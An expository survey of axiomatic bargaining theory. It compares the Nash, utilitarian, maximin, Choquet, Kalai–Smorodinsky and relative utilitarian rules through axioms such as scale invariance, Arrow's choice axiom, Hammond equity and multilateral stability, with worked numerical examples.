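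Choices from only some feasible sets can refute a welfare function. Suppose two people divide 10 units of money as (6, 4) and later divide 12 units as (5, 7). Maximising the minimum would give them equal utilities both times, but person 1's utility has fallen and person 2's has risen. These choices also rule out maximising the product. At the division that maximises the product, an extra unit of money must bring both people the same proportional gain in utility, and this gain shrinks as a person's share grows. If the proportional gains were equal at (6, 4), person 1's would be larger than person 2's at (5, 7). Maximising the sum is harder to refute, because if both utilities are equal to money, every division of a given amount has the same sum.

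The welfare functions are then much harder to tell apart. Suppose instead that the two people divide 10 units as (6, 4) and 12 units as (7, 5). Let person 1's utility from an amount m be m, and let person 2's be the smaller of 2m and m + 2. Both people then get a utility of 6 from the first agreement and 7 from the second. Each agreement maximises the minimum and the product of these utilities, and is among the divisions that maximise their sum. Even if we knew that the two people always maximised one of the three, we could not tell which from these agreements.

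## Which further axioms fix the form of the welfare function?

A few recorded agreements may fit the sum, the product and the minimum equally well. An axiom can separate these functions because it applies to infinitely many feasible sets. If a rule satisfies the axioms of the central theorem on all compact, comprehensive sets, and so maximises a continuous, weakly monotone W, one further axiom often determines W almost completely. As before, x R y means that the rule selects x from cmp{x, y}, and W(x) is the number t for which (t, ..., t) is exactly as good as x.

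### Scale invariance

If we multiply person 2's utilities in the opening example by 5, the three corners become (10, 5), (6, 15) and (4, 20). The three rules then choose among the corners as follows.

| Rule | Original choice | Choice after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | (10, 1) | (4, 20) |
| Product | (6, 3) | (6, 15) |
| Minimum | (4, 4) | (6, 15) |

Scale invariance requires a rule to select the same option when we multiply each person's utilities by a positive constant, which can differ from person to person. Only the product rule satisfies this.

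Xu and Yoshihara interpret the axiom in two ways. It may mean that the units of utility are arbitrary, or that the intensity of people's utility should not affect how the group divides its resources. The second interpretation comes from Ronald Dworkin's argument that society need not compensate people for expensive tastes. If someone develops such tastes and gets half as much utility from every bundle of goods, a scale-invariant rule still gives them the same bundle. Anyone who thinks the original utility numbers measure people's well-being on a common scale has little reason to accept the axiom.

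For strictly positive vectors, we can replace each utility with its logarithm. Multiplying a utility by a constant adds a constant to its logarithm, so the axiom implies that the comparison of x and y depends only on log x − log y. Let G be the set of these differences for which x R y. G has the following properties.

- If z and z′ are in G, so is z + z′, because we can make the two changes one after the other.
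- If z is in G, so is z/k for every positive whole number k. Otherwise z/k would be a change for the worse, and so would k such changes in a row, which add up to z.
- G is closed, because R is continuous. Together with the first two properties, this implies that G contains every positive multiple of its members and is convex.
- For every z, either z or −z is in G, because R is complete. But G does not contain everything, since lowering everyone's utility is a change for the worse.

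A closed convex cone that isn't the whole space lies on one side of some plane through the origin, so there are weights w₁, ..., wₙ, not all zero, with w₁z₁ + ... + wₙzₙ ≥ 0 for every z in G. If this sum is positive for some z, then −z is not in G, so z must be. Since G is closed, it also contains the plane itself, and is therefore exactly a half-space. No weight is negative, because G contains every change that benefits everyone. Hence x R y if and only if

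w₁ log x₁ + ... + wₙ log xₙ ≥ w₁ log y₁ + ... + wₙ log yₙ.

The rule therefore maximises a weighted Nash product. Nakada and Nakamura reach the same conclusion by applying a theorem of Bruno de Finetti to the logarithms. (If R may leave some vectors unranked, G can be smaller than a half-space, which leads to their coarse Nash solutions.)

We can scale the weights to add up to 1. For two people, W is then x₁ʷx₂¹⁻ʷ, where w is person 1's weight, and a single tie between vectors that differ in both coordinates determines w. For example, if the rule selects both (4, 4) and (16, 2) from their hull, w must be 1/3. In the opening example, the rule selects (4, 4) if w is below about 0.415, (10, 1) if it is above about 0.683, and (6, 3) in between. Scale invariance thus reduces the choice of a function to the choice of one number.

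### Vectors that contain zeros

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the argument covers only strictly positive vectors. Continuity extends the result to vectors in which someone gets zero. If every weight is positive, the weighted product approaches zero as positive vectors approach such a vector, so W must be zero there.

A weight can also be zero. The function W(x) = x₁ is continuous, weakly monotone and scale invariant, although it ignores everyone except person 1. Strong Pareto optimality excludes this function, but no rule satisfies strong Pareto optimality, Arrow's axiom, closed-graph continuity and scale invariance on the full domain, because every weighted product with positive weights violates strong Pareto optimality on cmp{(5, 0)}, as we saw for the unweighted product.

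Xu and Yoshihara's 2012 theorem avoids this conflict because every set in its domain contains a strictly positive vector and the rule must give everyone more than zero. Adding scale invariance and a mild continuity condition to their two conditions on hulls of pairs gives a weighted product with strictly positive weights. The continuity condition also applies only to hulls of pairs. If the rule selects x alone from cmp{x, y}, a small enough change in either vector does not alter which one it selects.

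The requirement that everyone gets more than zero is easy to overlook. Vincenzo Denicolò and Marco Mariotti stated in 2000 that any single-valued rule satisfying strong Pareto optimality, scale invariance and IIA selects a maximiser of a product with positive weights. As Xu and Yoshihara point out, the lexicographic rule that puts person 1 first satisfies all three conditions. From the triangle x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, it selects (1, 0), whereas maximising any product with positive weights would give both people something. Xu and Yoshihara's 2020 survey still repeats the theorem without this requirement. Allowing zero weights also repairs the theorem, since the lexicographic rule selects a maximiser of x₁.

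### Anonymity and the Nash rule

Under anonymity, a rule that selects a vector from a symmetric set also selects every rearrangement of it, so an efficient rule must select both corners of cmp{(2, 1), (1, 2)}. The weighted product must then be equal at both corners. It is 2 to the power w₁ at the first and 2 to the power w₂ at the second, so the two weights are equal. With more people, the rearrangements of (2, 1, ..., 1) give the same result. Scale invariance and anonymity therefore leave only the Nash rule.

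Xu and Yoshihara (2006) derive this rule without assuming continuity. Their proof uses the fact that two positive vectors with the same product can be rescaled into rearrangements of each other. For example, halving person 2's utilities turns (3, 12) and (6, 6) into (3, 6) and (6, 3). By efficiency and anonymity, the rule selects both rescaled vectors from their hull, so by scale invariance it selects both original vectors from the hull of the original pair.

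Now suppose x has a larger product than z. We can raise everyone's utility in z until its product equals that of x, and call the result z′. The rule selects both x and z′ from cmp{x, z′}, but not z, because z′ is better for everyone. By Arrow's axiom, it then selects x and rejects z from cmp{x, z}.

Several theorems characterise the Nash rule or its weighted versions on nonconvex sets. They differ mainly in the consistency they require between choices from different sets. All assume scale invariance, although Lin Zhou assumes it only for convex sets, which is closer to Nash's original idea that the units of expected utility are arbitrary.

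| Theorem | Consistency condition | Continuity | The rule selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaneko (1980) | Arrow's axiom | assumed | all maximisers of the product |
| Zhou (1997) | IIA | not assumed | one maximiser of a weighted product |
| Denicolò and Mariotti (2000) | IIA | not assumed | one maximiser of a weighted product |
| Xu and Yoshihara (2006) | Arrow's axiom | not assumed | all maximisers of the product |
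| Xu and Yoshihara (2011) | two conditions on hulls of pairs | not assumed | all maximisers of the product |
| Xu and Yoshihara (2012) | the same two conditions | for hulls of pairs only | all maximisers of a weighted product |

The 2006 proof shows that Mamoru Kaneko's assumption of continuity is redundant. In the 2011 version of their paper, Xu and Yoshihara explain that anonymity and scale invariance can replace continuity because together they imply whole surfaces of equally good vectors.

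Anonymity makes this possible. A rule that maximises the product and breaks ties lexicographically satisfies the other conditions without being continuous. More generally, Peters and Vermeulen (2012), in *WPO, COV and IIA bargaining solutions for non-convex bargaining problems*, show that without continuity, rules satisfying weak Pareto optimality, scale invariance and IIA maximise one weighted product, then another among the remaining ties, and so on. Qin, Tan and Wong (2023), in *On Iterated Nash Bargaining Solutions*, describe the single-valued rules of this kind by a matrix with one row of weights for each stage.

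For example, suppose three people face the hull of (2, 2, 2), (4, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 4), and the rows are (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). The first row gives the product of all three utilities, which is 8 at every corner. The second row gives the product of the first two utilities, which eliminates (1, 2, 4). The third row gives person 1's utility, which selects (4, 1, 2). In logarithms, each row that is independent of the earlier ones reduces the dimension of the set of tied vectors by one, so three independent rows always leave a single positive vector.

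Xu and Yoshihara also state, both in 2012 and in their survey, that weak Pareto optimality can replace strong Pareto optimality in the 2011 theorem. This appears to be a mistake, because an example in the 2012 paper contradicts it. The example is the rule that selects every weakly Pareto optimal vector that gives everyone more than zero. This rule is anonymous and scale invariant, and it satisfies the first condition on hulls, because a vector that is weakly Pareto optimal in a set is also weakly Pareto optimal in any subset that contains it. The second condition, as they formulate it, applies only when the rule selects only x and y from cmp{x, y}. This rule always selects other vectors too, so it satisfies the condition trivially, but it is not the Nash rule.

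One characterisation needs no consistency condition. In 1999 Mariotti proposed that a rule should never select x if some feasible vector is better than a rearrangement of x. Together with scale invariance, this axiom implies that the rule selects only maximisers of the product. In the opening example, (6, 3) is not better than (1, 10), the rearrangement of (10, 1). But if we divide person 1's utilities by 4, the options become (1.5, 3) and (2.5, 1), and (1.5, 3) is better for both people than (1, 2.5). The rule therefore rejects (2.5, 1) from the rescaled set and, by scale invariance, (10, 1) from the original. For two people, a suitable rescaling exists whenever one positive vector has a larger product than another.

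This argument depends heavily on scale invariance. Comparing a vector with a rearrangement of another means comparing one person's utility with a different person's, and scale invariance lets us choose the units for that comparison. Someone who accepts Mariotti's axiom because utilities are comparable may well reject scale invariance for the same reason.

Other conditions that give the Nash rule on convex sets can give a different rule on nonconvex ones. John Conley and Simon Wilkie's 1996 rule is single-valued and continuous, and agrees with Nash's on convex sets, but satisfies a monotonicity condition instead of Arrow's axiom. From cmp{(1, 36), (2, 18), (36, 1)} it selects (2, 2), whose product is 4, although all three corners have a product of 36. In *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, Nakamura (2025) weakens IIA and still obtains weighted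 products, but of normalised utilities.

### Hammond equity and the minimum

Suppose instead that utilities are comparable and we drop scale invariance. In 1976 Peter Hammond proposed a condition, now called Hammond equity, for conflicts between two people when everyone else is unaffected. If the worse-off person gains and the better-off person loses, but their order stays the same, the new vector is at least as good as the old one, however large the loss. For example, (2, 3) is at least as good as (1, 100), even though person 1 gains only one unit and person 2 loses 97.

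Together with continuity and weak monotonicity, Hammond equity implies that W is the minimum. For example, monotonicity gives W(3, 9) ≥ W(3, 3) = 3. For a small ε > 0, Hammond equity ranks (3 + ε, 3 + 2ε) at least as high as (3, 9), since person 1 gains and is still worse off than person 2. As ε shrinks to zero, continuity gives W(3, 3) ≥ W(3, 9), so W(3, 9) = 3.

With more people, we apply the condition to one pair at a time. From (3, 9, 7) we can move first to (3 + ε, 3 + 2ε, 7) and then to (3 + 2ε, 3 + 2ε, 3 + 3ε), and neither move lowers welfare. Letting ε shrink to zero gives W(3, 9, 7) = 3. The same procedure brings any vector as close as we like to one where everyone has the lowest utility in the original.

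Characterisations of this kind usually also assume anonymity, but here it follows from the other conditions because Hammond equity applies whichever person is worse off. If we assumed Hammond equity only when person 1 is worse off, we would need anonymity to conclude that W(9, 3) is also 3. Without anonymity, W could equal x₁ when person 1 is worse off and the average of x₁ and x₂ when person 1 is better off.

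Leximin also satisfies Hammond equity but is not continuous. Anyone who accepts Hammond equity therefore has to give up either continuity or strong Pareto optimality.

Under the weaker Pigou–Dalton principle, a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person is an improvement if nothing is lost and their order stays the same. The move from (1, 100) to (2, 99) qualifies but the move to (2, 3) does not, so the principle is compatible with the product and many other functions. Xu and Yoshihara limit Hammond's idea differently in their characterisation of the equitable Nash solution, applying it only to pairs of vectors that the rule already treats as equally good in a direct comparison. From the hull of (12, 36), (18, 24), (24, 18) and (36, 12), where every corner has a product of 432, their rule selects (18, 24) and (24, 18).

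### When the weights depend on who is ahead

Another family treats the minimum and the sum as special cases. Ok and Zhou (2000), in *The Choquet Bargaining Solutions*, study rules that maximise a Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet. Such a function is linear on every set of vectors that rank the people in the same order, but its weights can change when the order changes. For two people, it has the form

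- W(x) = ax₁ + (1 − a)x₂ if x₁ ≥ x₂,
- W(x) = bx₁ + (1 − b)x₂ if x₁ ≤ x₂,

where a and b are between 0 and 1. The two formulas agree when x₁ = x₂. If a = b, W is a weighted sum. If a = 0 and b = 1, it is the minimum.

This form follows from an invariance condition weaker than the one behind the sum. Suppose that adding the same vector z to both x and y never changes how they compare, provided that x, y and z rank the people in the same order. An equal vector is compatible with either order. Now let x and y both put person 1 ahead, with W(x) = s and W(y) = t. Since x is as good as (s, s), adding y to both shows that x + y is as good as (s, s) + y. Since y is as good as (t, t), adding (s, s) to both shows that this is as good as (s + t, s + t). Hence

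W(x + y) = W(x) + W(y).

A continuous function with this property is linear on the vectors with x₁ ≥ x₂ and, by the same argument, linear on those with x₂ ≥ x₁. Any vector with x₁ ≥ x₂ is a combination of (1, 0) and (1, 1), so a = W(1, 0). Likewise, 1 − b = W(0, 1). If we allowed any ordering of the people in z, we could add (1, 0) and (0, 1), so W(1, 0) + W(0, 1) would have to be 1. Then a = b, which leaves only weighted sums.

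For example, let a = 0.3 and b = 0.6. Person 1's weight is then 0.3 when ahead and 0.6 when behind, so W(10, 1) is 3.7 and W(1, 10) is 4.6. This function gives each person more weight when behind, but still favours person 2. Because a ≤ b, it is quasiconcave, and we can also write it as the smaller of two weighted sums, 0.3x₁ + 0.7x₂ and 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂. In *Multi-Utilitarian Bargaining Solutions*, Hinojosa, Mármol and Zarzuelo (2007) include the inequality-averse Choquet solutions in a wider class, apparently named for its use of several utilitarian criteria at once.

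Under anonymity, only one number remains, the weight c of whoever is worse off. The opening example then gives the following values.

| Option | c = 0.5 | c = 0.6 | c = 2/3 | c = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | **5.5** | **4.6** | **4** | 3.25 |
| (6, 3) | 4.5 | 4.2 | **4** | 3.75 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | **4** | **4** |

No value of c makes (6, 3) the only choice. The three options lie on a straight line, and person 1 gets at least as much as person 2 in each, so W is linear along that line and (6, 3), the middle option, can at best tie. The product rule does select (6, 3), because its trade-off between the two people changes gradually as one gets further ahead, whereas the trade-off in a Choquet solution changes only when the order of who has more switches.

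That abrupt change can favour exact equality. Suppose c = 2/3 and the feasible set is x₁ + sx₂ ≤ 12. The rule then selects the equal vector for every s strictly between 1/2 and 2, because moving away from equality would raise welfare only if the person who gets ahead gained more than two units for each unit the other lost.

With n people, the corresponding function depends on 2ⁿ − 2 numbers, one for each group other than the empty group and the whole population. Each number is the welfare level when everyone in the group has one unit and everyone else has zero. Anonymity reduces these to n − 1, because only the group's size matters. Each person's weight then depends only on their position in the ranking, as in the generalised Gini functions that economists use to measure inequality.

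### Consistency when people leave

All these axioms apply to a fixed group. Terje Lensberg's 1987 condition of multilateral stability connects choices by groups of different sizes. Suppose a group selects x, and some members leave with the utilities x gives them. The remaining members then face a smaller problem, which consists of the utilities they could have while those who left keep theirs. Stability requires the rule to give the remaining members the same utilities that x gave them, so nobody has a reason to renegotiate.

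Lensberg considered single-valued rules on convex, comprehensive sets, for all finite groups drawn from an infinite population. A rule is Pareto optimal, continuous and stable if and only if it maximises a function of the form

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + ... + fₙ(xₙ),

where each fᵢ is increasing and belongs to person i whatever group that person is in, and the sum is strictly quasiconcave. This function is additively separable. The theorem doesn't assume IIA or an ordering, so consistency across groups takes the place of consistency across feasible sets.

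The Nash rule fits this form with fᵢ(xᵢ) = log xᵢ when utilities are positive. The ordinary sum is additively separable too, but it isn't strictly quasiconcave and can have several maximisers on a convex set. If we add scale invariance, the earlier argument leaves only weighted sums of logarithms.

Under separability, the trade-off between two people does not depend on a third person whose utility stays the same. One generalised Gini function for three people gives the worst-off a weight of 3, the middle person 2 and the best-off 1.

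- If person 3 has 4, (4, 4, 4) scores 24 and (6, 3, 4) scores 23.
- If person 3 has 10, (4, 4, 10) scores 30 and (6, 3, 10) scores 31.

The group therefore selects (4, 4, 4) from the hull of the first pair and (6, 3, 10) from the hull of the second. If person 3 leaves with the agreed utility, persons 1 and 2 face cmp{(6, 3), (4, 4)} in both cases. Stability would require them to select only (4, 4) after the first agreement and only (6, 3) after the second, which no choice rule can do because the set is the same.

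The minimum fails a similar test. Maximin accepts (6, 3, 2) from cmp{(6, 3, 2), (4, 4, 2)}, since person 3 cannot get more than 2. Once person 3 has left, maximin rejects (6, 3) in favour of (4, 4).

Additive separability restricts W even when there are only two people and nobody else whose utility could matter. Take the anonymous Choquet function with c = 2/3 and multiply it by 3, so that it equals twice the smaller utility plus the larger. It ranks (1, 1) and (3, 0) equally, with a score of 3, and also ranks (3, 3) and (7, 1) equally, with a score of 9. If it had the same ordering as f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), then

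f₁(1) + f₂(1) = f₁(3) + f₂(0),
f₁(3) + f₂(3) = f₁(7) + f₂(1).

Adding the equations and cancelling common terms gives f₁(1) + f₂(3) = f₁(7) + f₂(0). So (1, 3) and (7, 0) would have to be equally good, but their scores are 5 and 7.

Whether this is a defect depends on why we care about inequality. If we care because a unit of utility matters more when a person has less, a separable function can express that through the curvature of each fᵢ. But someone who cares about people's relative positions will think that person 3's level affects how much the gap between persons 1 and 2 matters, even after person 3 has left the negotiations. On this view, stability requires the remaining people to ignore something relevant.

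## Can welfare be measured relative to the feasible set?

Arrow's choice axiom also requires a group to ignore outcomes that are no longer feasible, even though they may affect what each person can reasonably expect. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule takes such expectations into account. Howard Raiffa proposed it in 1953, and Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky gave it an axiomatic basis in 1975. It starts from the most each person could get in the feasible set, which Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, calls an aspiration payoff. The rule gives everyone the same fraction of their maximum and makes that fraction as large as possible.

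Suppose the feasible set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each person's maximum is 1, so the rule selects (1/2, 1/2). Now suppose person 2 can get at most 1/2. Person 1's maximum is still 1, so person 1 must get twice as much as person 2, and the rule selects (2/3, 1/3). But (1/2, 1/2) is still feasible, so the rule violates the Chernoff half of Arrow's axiom. No fixed W can fit both choices exactly, because W(1/2, 1/2) would have to be both greater and less than W(2/3, 1/3).

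The sum fits these two choices inclusively, because both vectors have a total of 1. Other choices rule out even an inclusive fit. From the convex set with corners (0, 0), (0, 10), (6, 6) and (10, 0), the rule selects (6, 6). If the set shrinks to the one with corners (0, 0), (0, 6), (6, 6) and (8, 0), the maxima become 8 and 6, and the rule selects (6.4, 4.8). Since (6.5, 5) was feasible in the first set, a weakly monotone W would have to satisfy

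W(6, 6) ≥ W(6.5, 5) > W(6.4, 4.8) ≥ W(6, 6),

which is impossible.

### Should lost opportunities matter?

Capping person 2's utility in the triangle removes only outcomes that are better for person 2 than (1/2, 1/2). If (1/2, 1/2) was a compromise between competing claims, the cap makes person 2's claim look weaker without changing person 1's. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa raised objections of this kind to Nash's IIA in 1957, and William Thomson asks in his surveys of bargaining theory why a compromise shouldn't move against someone when the set shrinks at that person's expense. Nakamura's version of the criticism is that such axioms require consistency even when the balance of bargaining power changes significantly.

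A similar objection applies when sets grow. From the convex set with corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and (1, 0), the Nash rule selects (0.75, 0.75). Suppose the set expands to have corners (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.7) and (1, 0). For every positive utility that person 1 could get before, person 2 can now get more. But the Nash rule now selects (1, 0.7), so person 2's utility falls from 0.75 to 0.7. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced IIA with a monotonicity condition that rules this out. Here, their rule raises both people's utility from 0.75 to about 0.77.

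Nash had two replies to the case for responsiveness. The first, which we saw in Peters and Wakker, is that agreement should be easier when there are fewer alternatives to reject. The second, according to *independence and implementation* (2011), a post on an economics blog, is that people usually don't know exactly which alternatives are available, and that a proposed compromise competes only with others that are not too different from it. On this view, person 2's best conceivable outcome is too different from the compromise to affect the comparison.

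The information argument is convincing when the maximum is speculative, but less so when everyone knows about a legal or physical limit on what one person can get. Kıbrıs also points out that we can read a bargaining rule as a prediction or as a recommendation, and that an axiom may suit one application but not another. A cap on person 2's utility could weaken their position in a negotiation without giving an arbitrator any reason to award them less.

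### Dividing by each person's maximum

Nakamura keeps the idea of maximising a welfare function but applies the function to fractions of what each person could get. For each set X, let bᵢ(X) be person i's maximum, which we assume is positive. The rule then selects the vectors in X that maximise

W(x₁/b₁(X), ..., xₙ/bₙ(X)).

The function W is the same for every set, but the numbers we put into it depend on the set.

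Nakamura interprets bᵢ(X) as person i's ability and asks how a planner should treat people who are responsible for their abilities. In one example, capital is divided between Ann and Bob, and Ann is much more productive. If she is more productive because of innate talent or her parents' income, there is a case for giving Bob more capital as compensation. If they had nearly equal talents and the same opportunities, but Bob made less effort, Nakamura thinks the division should reflect the difference in their abilities.

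Nakamura combines a restricted version of Arrow's axiom with four axioms that we have already met: scale invariance, anonymity, closed-graph continuity and intermediate Pareto, which requires weak Pareto optimality and at least one strongly Pareto optimal choice. The restricted version, Arrow's axiom for equal maxima, requires the following:

if Y ⊆ X, everyone has the same maximum in X, everyone has the same maximum in Y, and F(X) ∩ Y is nonempty, then F(Y) = F(X) ∩ Y.

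The rule satisfies the four axioms other than continuity if and only if it selects the vectors that rank highest, after division by the maxima, under some weakly monotone, symmetric and homogeneous ordering. An ordering is homogeneous if multiplying two vectors by the same positive number never changes how they compare. The rule satisfies all five axioms if and only if it selects the vectors that maximise W, after the same division, for some continuous, weakly monotone and symmetric function W with W(αx) = αW(x) for every α > 0.

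The restricted version of Arrow's axiom is enough because scale invariance lets us rescale every set so that everyone's maximum is 1. The choice from the rescaled set determines the choice from the original. The axiom therefore needs to connect only sets with equal maxima, and it doesn't apply to the triangle and its capped version. If we required Arrow's axiom for all sets, only the Nash rule would remain, by the result in the previous section. The Nash rule also belongs to Nakamura's class, since dividing by the maxima divides every product in a set by the same number.

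The proof follows that of the central theorem, but uses symmetric hulls. The symmetric hull of x and y contains every nonnegative vector that is no larger in any coordinate than some rearrangement of x or y. Everyone has the same maximum in this hull, so the restricted axiom applies. We write x R y if the rule selects x from the hull.

Intermediate Pareto implies that the rule selects a rearrangement of x or y. Anonymity then implies that it selects x or y itself, so R is complete. R is transitive by the domino argument applied to the symmetric hull of three vectors. Scale invariance, with the same constant for everyone, makes R homogeneous.

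Now take any set X in which everyone has the same maximum. It may not contain the symmetric hull of two of its members, because some rearrangements may be infeasible. We therefore add every rearrangement of the vectors in X and call the larger set X\*. By anonymity, the rule selects from X\* at least one vector that is in X, so F(X) = F(X\*) ∩ X. Since X\* contains the symmetric hull of any two vectors in X, the argument from the central theorem shows that R fits the choices from X. For a general set, we divide by the maxima, apply R, and multiply back. With continuity, we can define W(x) as the number t for which x is exactly as good as (t, ..., t), as before.

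### From relative maximin to relative utilitarianism

If W is the minimum, we get relative maximin, which maximises the smallest fraction. If W is the mean, we get relative utilitarianism, which maximises the sum of the fractions. In the opening example, the maxima are 10 and 4, so these rules choose differently from maximin and utilitarianism.

| Option | As fractions of the maxima | Minimum | Mean |
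|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | (1, 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| (6, 3) | (0.6, 0.75) | **0.6** | 0.675 |
| (4, 4) | (0.4, 1) | 0.4 | **0.7** |

Without the division, the sum favoured (10, 1) and the minimum favoured (4, 4).

Nakamura obtains a family between these two rules by adding two axioms for sets with equal maxima. One is the compromise condition that we met earlier. The other says that if everyone gains the same amount in every outcome, the chosen vectors change by that amount. The rule then maximises the smallest of several weighted averages,

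W(x) = min over w in 𝒲 of (w₁x₁ + ... + wₙxₙ),

where each xᵢ is now a fraction of person i's maximum, and 𝒲 is a closed, convex and symmetric set of weights. The more weights 𝒲 contains, the more averse the rule is to inequality.

To derive this formula, we first extend W to vectors with negative entries, using the fact that the addition axiom implies W(x + (t, ..., t)) = W(x) + t. The vectors with W(x) ≥ 0 then form a cone, which is closed because W is continuous and homogeneous, and convex by the compromise condition. The cone is therefore the set of vectors that satisfy w₁x₁ + ... + wₙxₙ ≥ 0 for every weight vector w in some collection. By monotonicity no weight is negative, so we can scale each w so that its entries add up to 1. Now W(x) ≥ t exactly when x − (t, ..., t) is in the cone, which means that the weighted average w₁x₁ + ... + wₙxₙ is at least t for every w in the collection.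 So W(x) is the smallest of these averages.

For two people, the only number left to choose is c, the weight on the smaller fraction, which lies between 1/2 and 1. The welfare function is the anonymous Choquet function applied to fractions instead of utilities. In the opening example, the rule selects (4, 4) if c is below 5/9 and (6, 3) if it is above. Without the division, no value of c made (6, 3) the only choice, because person 1 was never behind person 2. In fractions, person 1 is ahead at (10, 1) but behind at (6, 3).

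With more people, the family also includes mixtures of the mean and the minimum, and generalised Gini functions. Nakamura adds the mean minus θ times the standard deviation, for θ between 0 and 1. This range is correct for two people, but θ = 1 is too large for three. The function is then about −0.24 at (1, 1, 10) and 0 at (0, 0, 0), so it isn't weakly monotone. With n people, θ can be at most 1/√(n − 1).

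If we add Hammond equity for sets with equal maxima to the five axioms of the representation theorem, only relative maximin remains, which is one end of the family. If we instead add the addition axiom and separability for such sets, relative utilitarianism, the other end, follows for three or more people. For two people these conditions are not enough, because any function that gives fixed positive weights to the smaller and the larger fraction satisfies them.

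### Relative maximin and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule

Relative maximin keeps ties that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule breaks. In the opening example, relative maximin selects every vector (6, s) with s between 2.4 and 3. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects only (6, 2.4), where both people get exactly 60% of their maximum, although person 2 could get 0.6 units more without person 1 getting less.

The two rules are therefore related in the same way as maximin and the egalitarian solution. Nakamura shows that weak Pareto optimality, scale invariance, strong symmetry and Arrow's axiom for equal maxima characterise the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. For two people, weakening intermediate Pareto to weak Pareto optimality in the theorem about the family adds only the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Whether this holds for more people is an open question.

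Even after we divide by the maxima, no weakly monotone function fits the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule exactly. For each t between 0 and 1, the rule selects only (t, t) from the symmetric hull of (t, 1), so our gap argument against the egalitarian solution applies here too.

On convex sets, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and relative maximin coincide for two people but not for three, although Nakamura states the result without this restriction. Suppose persons 1 and 2 can divide one unit between them, and person 3 can get up to one unit however they divide it. Everyone's maximum is 1, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). Relative maximin also accepts (1/2, 1/2, 1), which gives person 3 half a unit more without taking anything from the others.

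### Opposite responses to a lower maximum

The case against IIA was that a person whose opportunities shrink should not expect the same compromise. Relative maximin often gives that person less, but relative utilitarianism can favour them. In the original triangle, relative utilitarianism accepts every efficient point. Once we cap person 2's utility at 1/2, each unit for person 2 counts twice as much as a unit for person 1, so the rule accepts only (1/2, 1/2), the best remaining outcome for person 2.

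An example from Kıbrıs shows the same effect. The European Union and a candidate country negotiate the tariff t that the candidate will charge on EU goods. In one version, the EU's utility is 1 − t and the candidate's is √t, and both get zero if they fail to agree. Suppose a new rule prohibits tariffs above 0.5.

| Rule | Tariff without the limit | Tariff with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.33 | 0.33 |
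| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Relative utilitarian | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The limit lowers the candidate's maximum from 1 to about 0.71. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule then lowers the tariff, which hurts the candidate. Relative utilitarianism doubles the tariff, because the same gain for the candidate is now a larger fraction of its maximum.

This complicates Nakamura's interpretation in terms of effort. Under scale invariance, a person who becomes twice as productive in every outcome gets twice as much. But if effort raises only the person's best outcome, relative utilitarianism can give that person less. Anyone who accepts the argument about weakened claims has a reason to prefer relative maximin or the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, but that reason doesn't extend to every rule that depends on the maxima.

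Nakamura also suggests dividing each utility by bᵢ(X)ᵖ, where p is between 0 and 1, to represent partial responsibility. When p = 0, W depends only on the utilities, and when p = 1, each utility is divided by bᵢ(X). If W is the mean, the rule chooses (10, 1) in the opening example when p is below about 0.76 and (4, 4) when p is above that. Nakamura leaves the axioms for such rules to future work.

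### A group that follows expected utility

*Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2024) also lets the ranking depend on the feasible set, but uses a different standard of rationality for the group. The group's choices from each set should be the best outcomes under some preference that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Under these axioms, the value of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes.

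An expected-utility preference cannot rank a lottery above all of its possible outcomes. The Nash rule violates this condition on cmp{(1, 0.5), (0.5, 1)}. Without lotteries, it selects both corners, each with a product of 0.5. If the group can toss a coin between them, (0.75, 0.75) becomes feasible. Its product is 0.5625, so the rule now selects only the coin toss and rejects both corners. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also violates the condition, since it selects (0.5, 0.5) without lotteries and only (0.75, 0.75) with them.

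Relative utilitarianism passes. Each person's maximum is 1 with or without lotteries, and the total is 1.5 at both corners and at every mixture of them. The rule therefore selects both corners when there are no lotteries, and also selects every mixture of them when lotteries are allowed. More generally, lotteries never raise anyone's maximum, so allowing them does not change the weights.

Peitler turns this test into the first of six axioms.

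- No benefit of randomisation: anything the rule selects from a set, it also selects when all lotteries over that set become feasible.
- Convexity: if the feasible set is convex, so is the set of selected vectors.
- Strong Pareto optimality.
- Scale invariance.
- Weak symmetry, which is the same condition as anonymity.
- Weak IIA: Arrow's axiom holds when the smaller set leaves everyone's maximum unchanged.

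A rule satisfies all six axioms if and only if it is relative utilitarianism. The domain includes every compact set of nonnegative vectors that contains the origin and in which each person can get something. Peitler credits earlier works with versions of weak IIA, including Roth's *Independence of irrelevant alternatives, and solutions to Nash's bargaining problem* (1977).

The proof for two people uses the five vectors (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, a) and (a, 1), where a is between 0 and 1. Strong Pareto optimality and weak symmetry require the rule to select both (1, a) and (a, 1). If we allow lotteries, the rule still selects both by the first axiom, and by convexity it selects the line segment between them. The points on this segment are the only Pareto optimal vectors, so the rule selects nothing else.

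Now take any set S in which both maxima are 1, and let 1 + a be the largest total in S. S lies within the larger set we just considered, and some vector in S lies on the line where the total is 1 + a. By weak IIA, the rule selects exactly the vectors in S on this line, which are those with the largest total. Scale invariance extends the result to sets with other maxima.

Peitler shows that if we drop scale invariance and strengthen weak IIA to Arrow's full axiom, the only remaining rule is ordinary utilitarianism. Together with the characterisation of the Nash rule, this gives a choice between three properties.

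| Rule | Arrow's axiom | Scale invariance | No benefit of randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | yes | yes | no |
| Utilitarian | yes | no | yes |
| Relative utilitarian | no | yes | yes |

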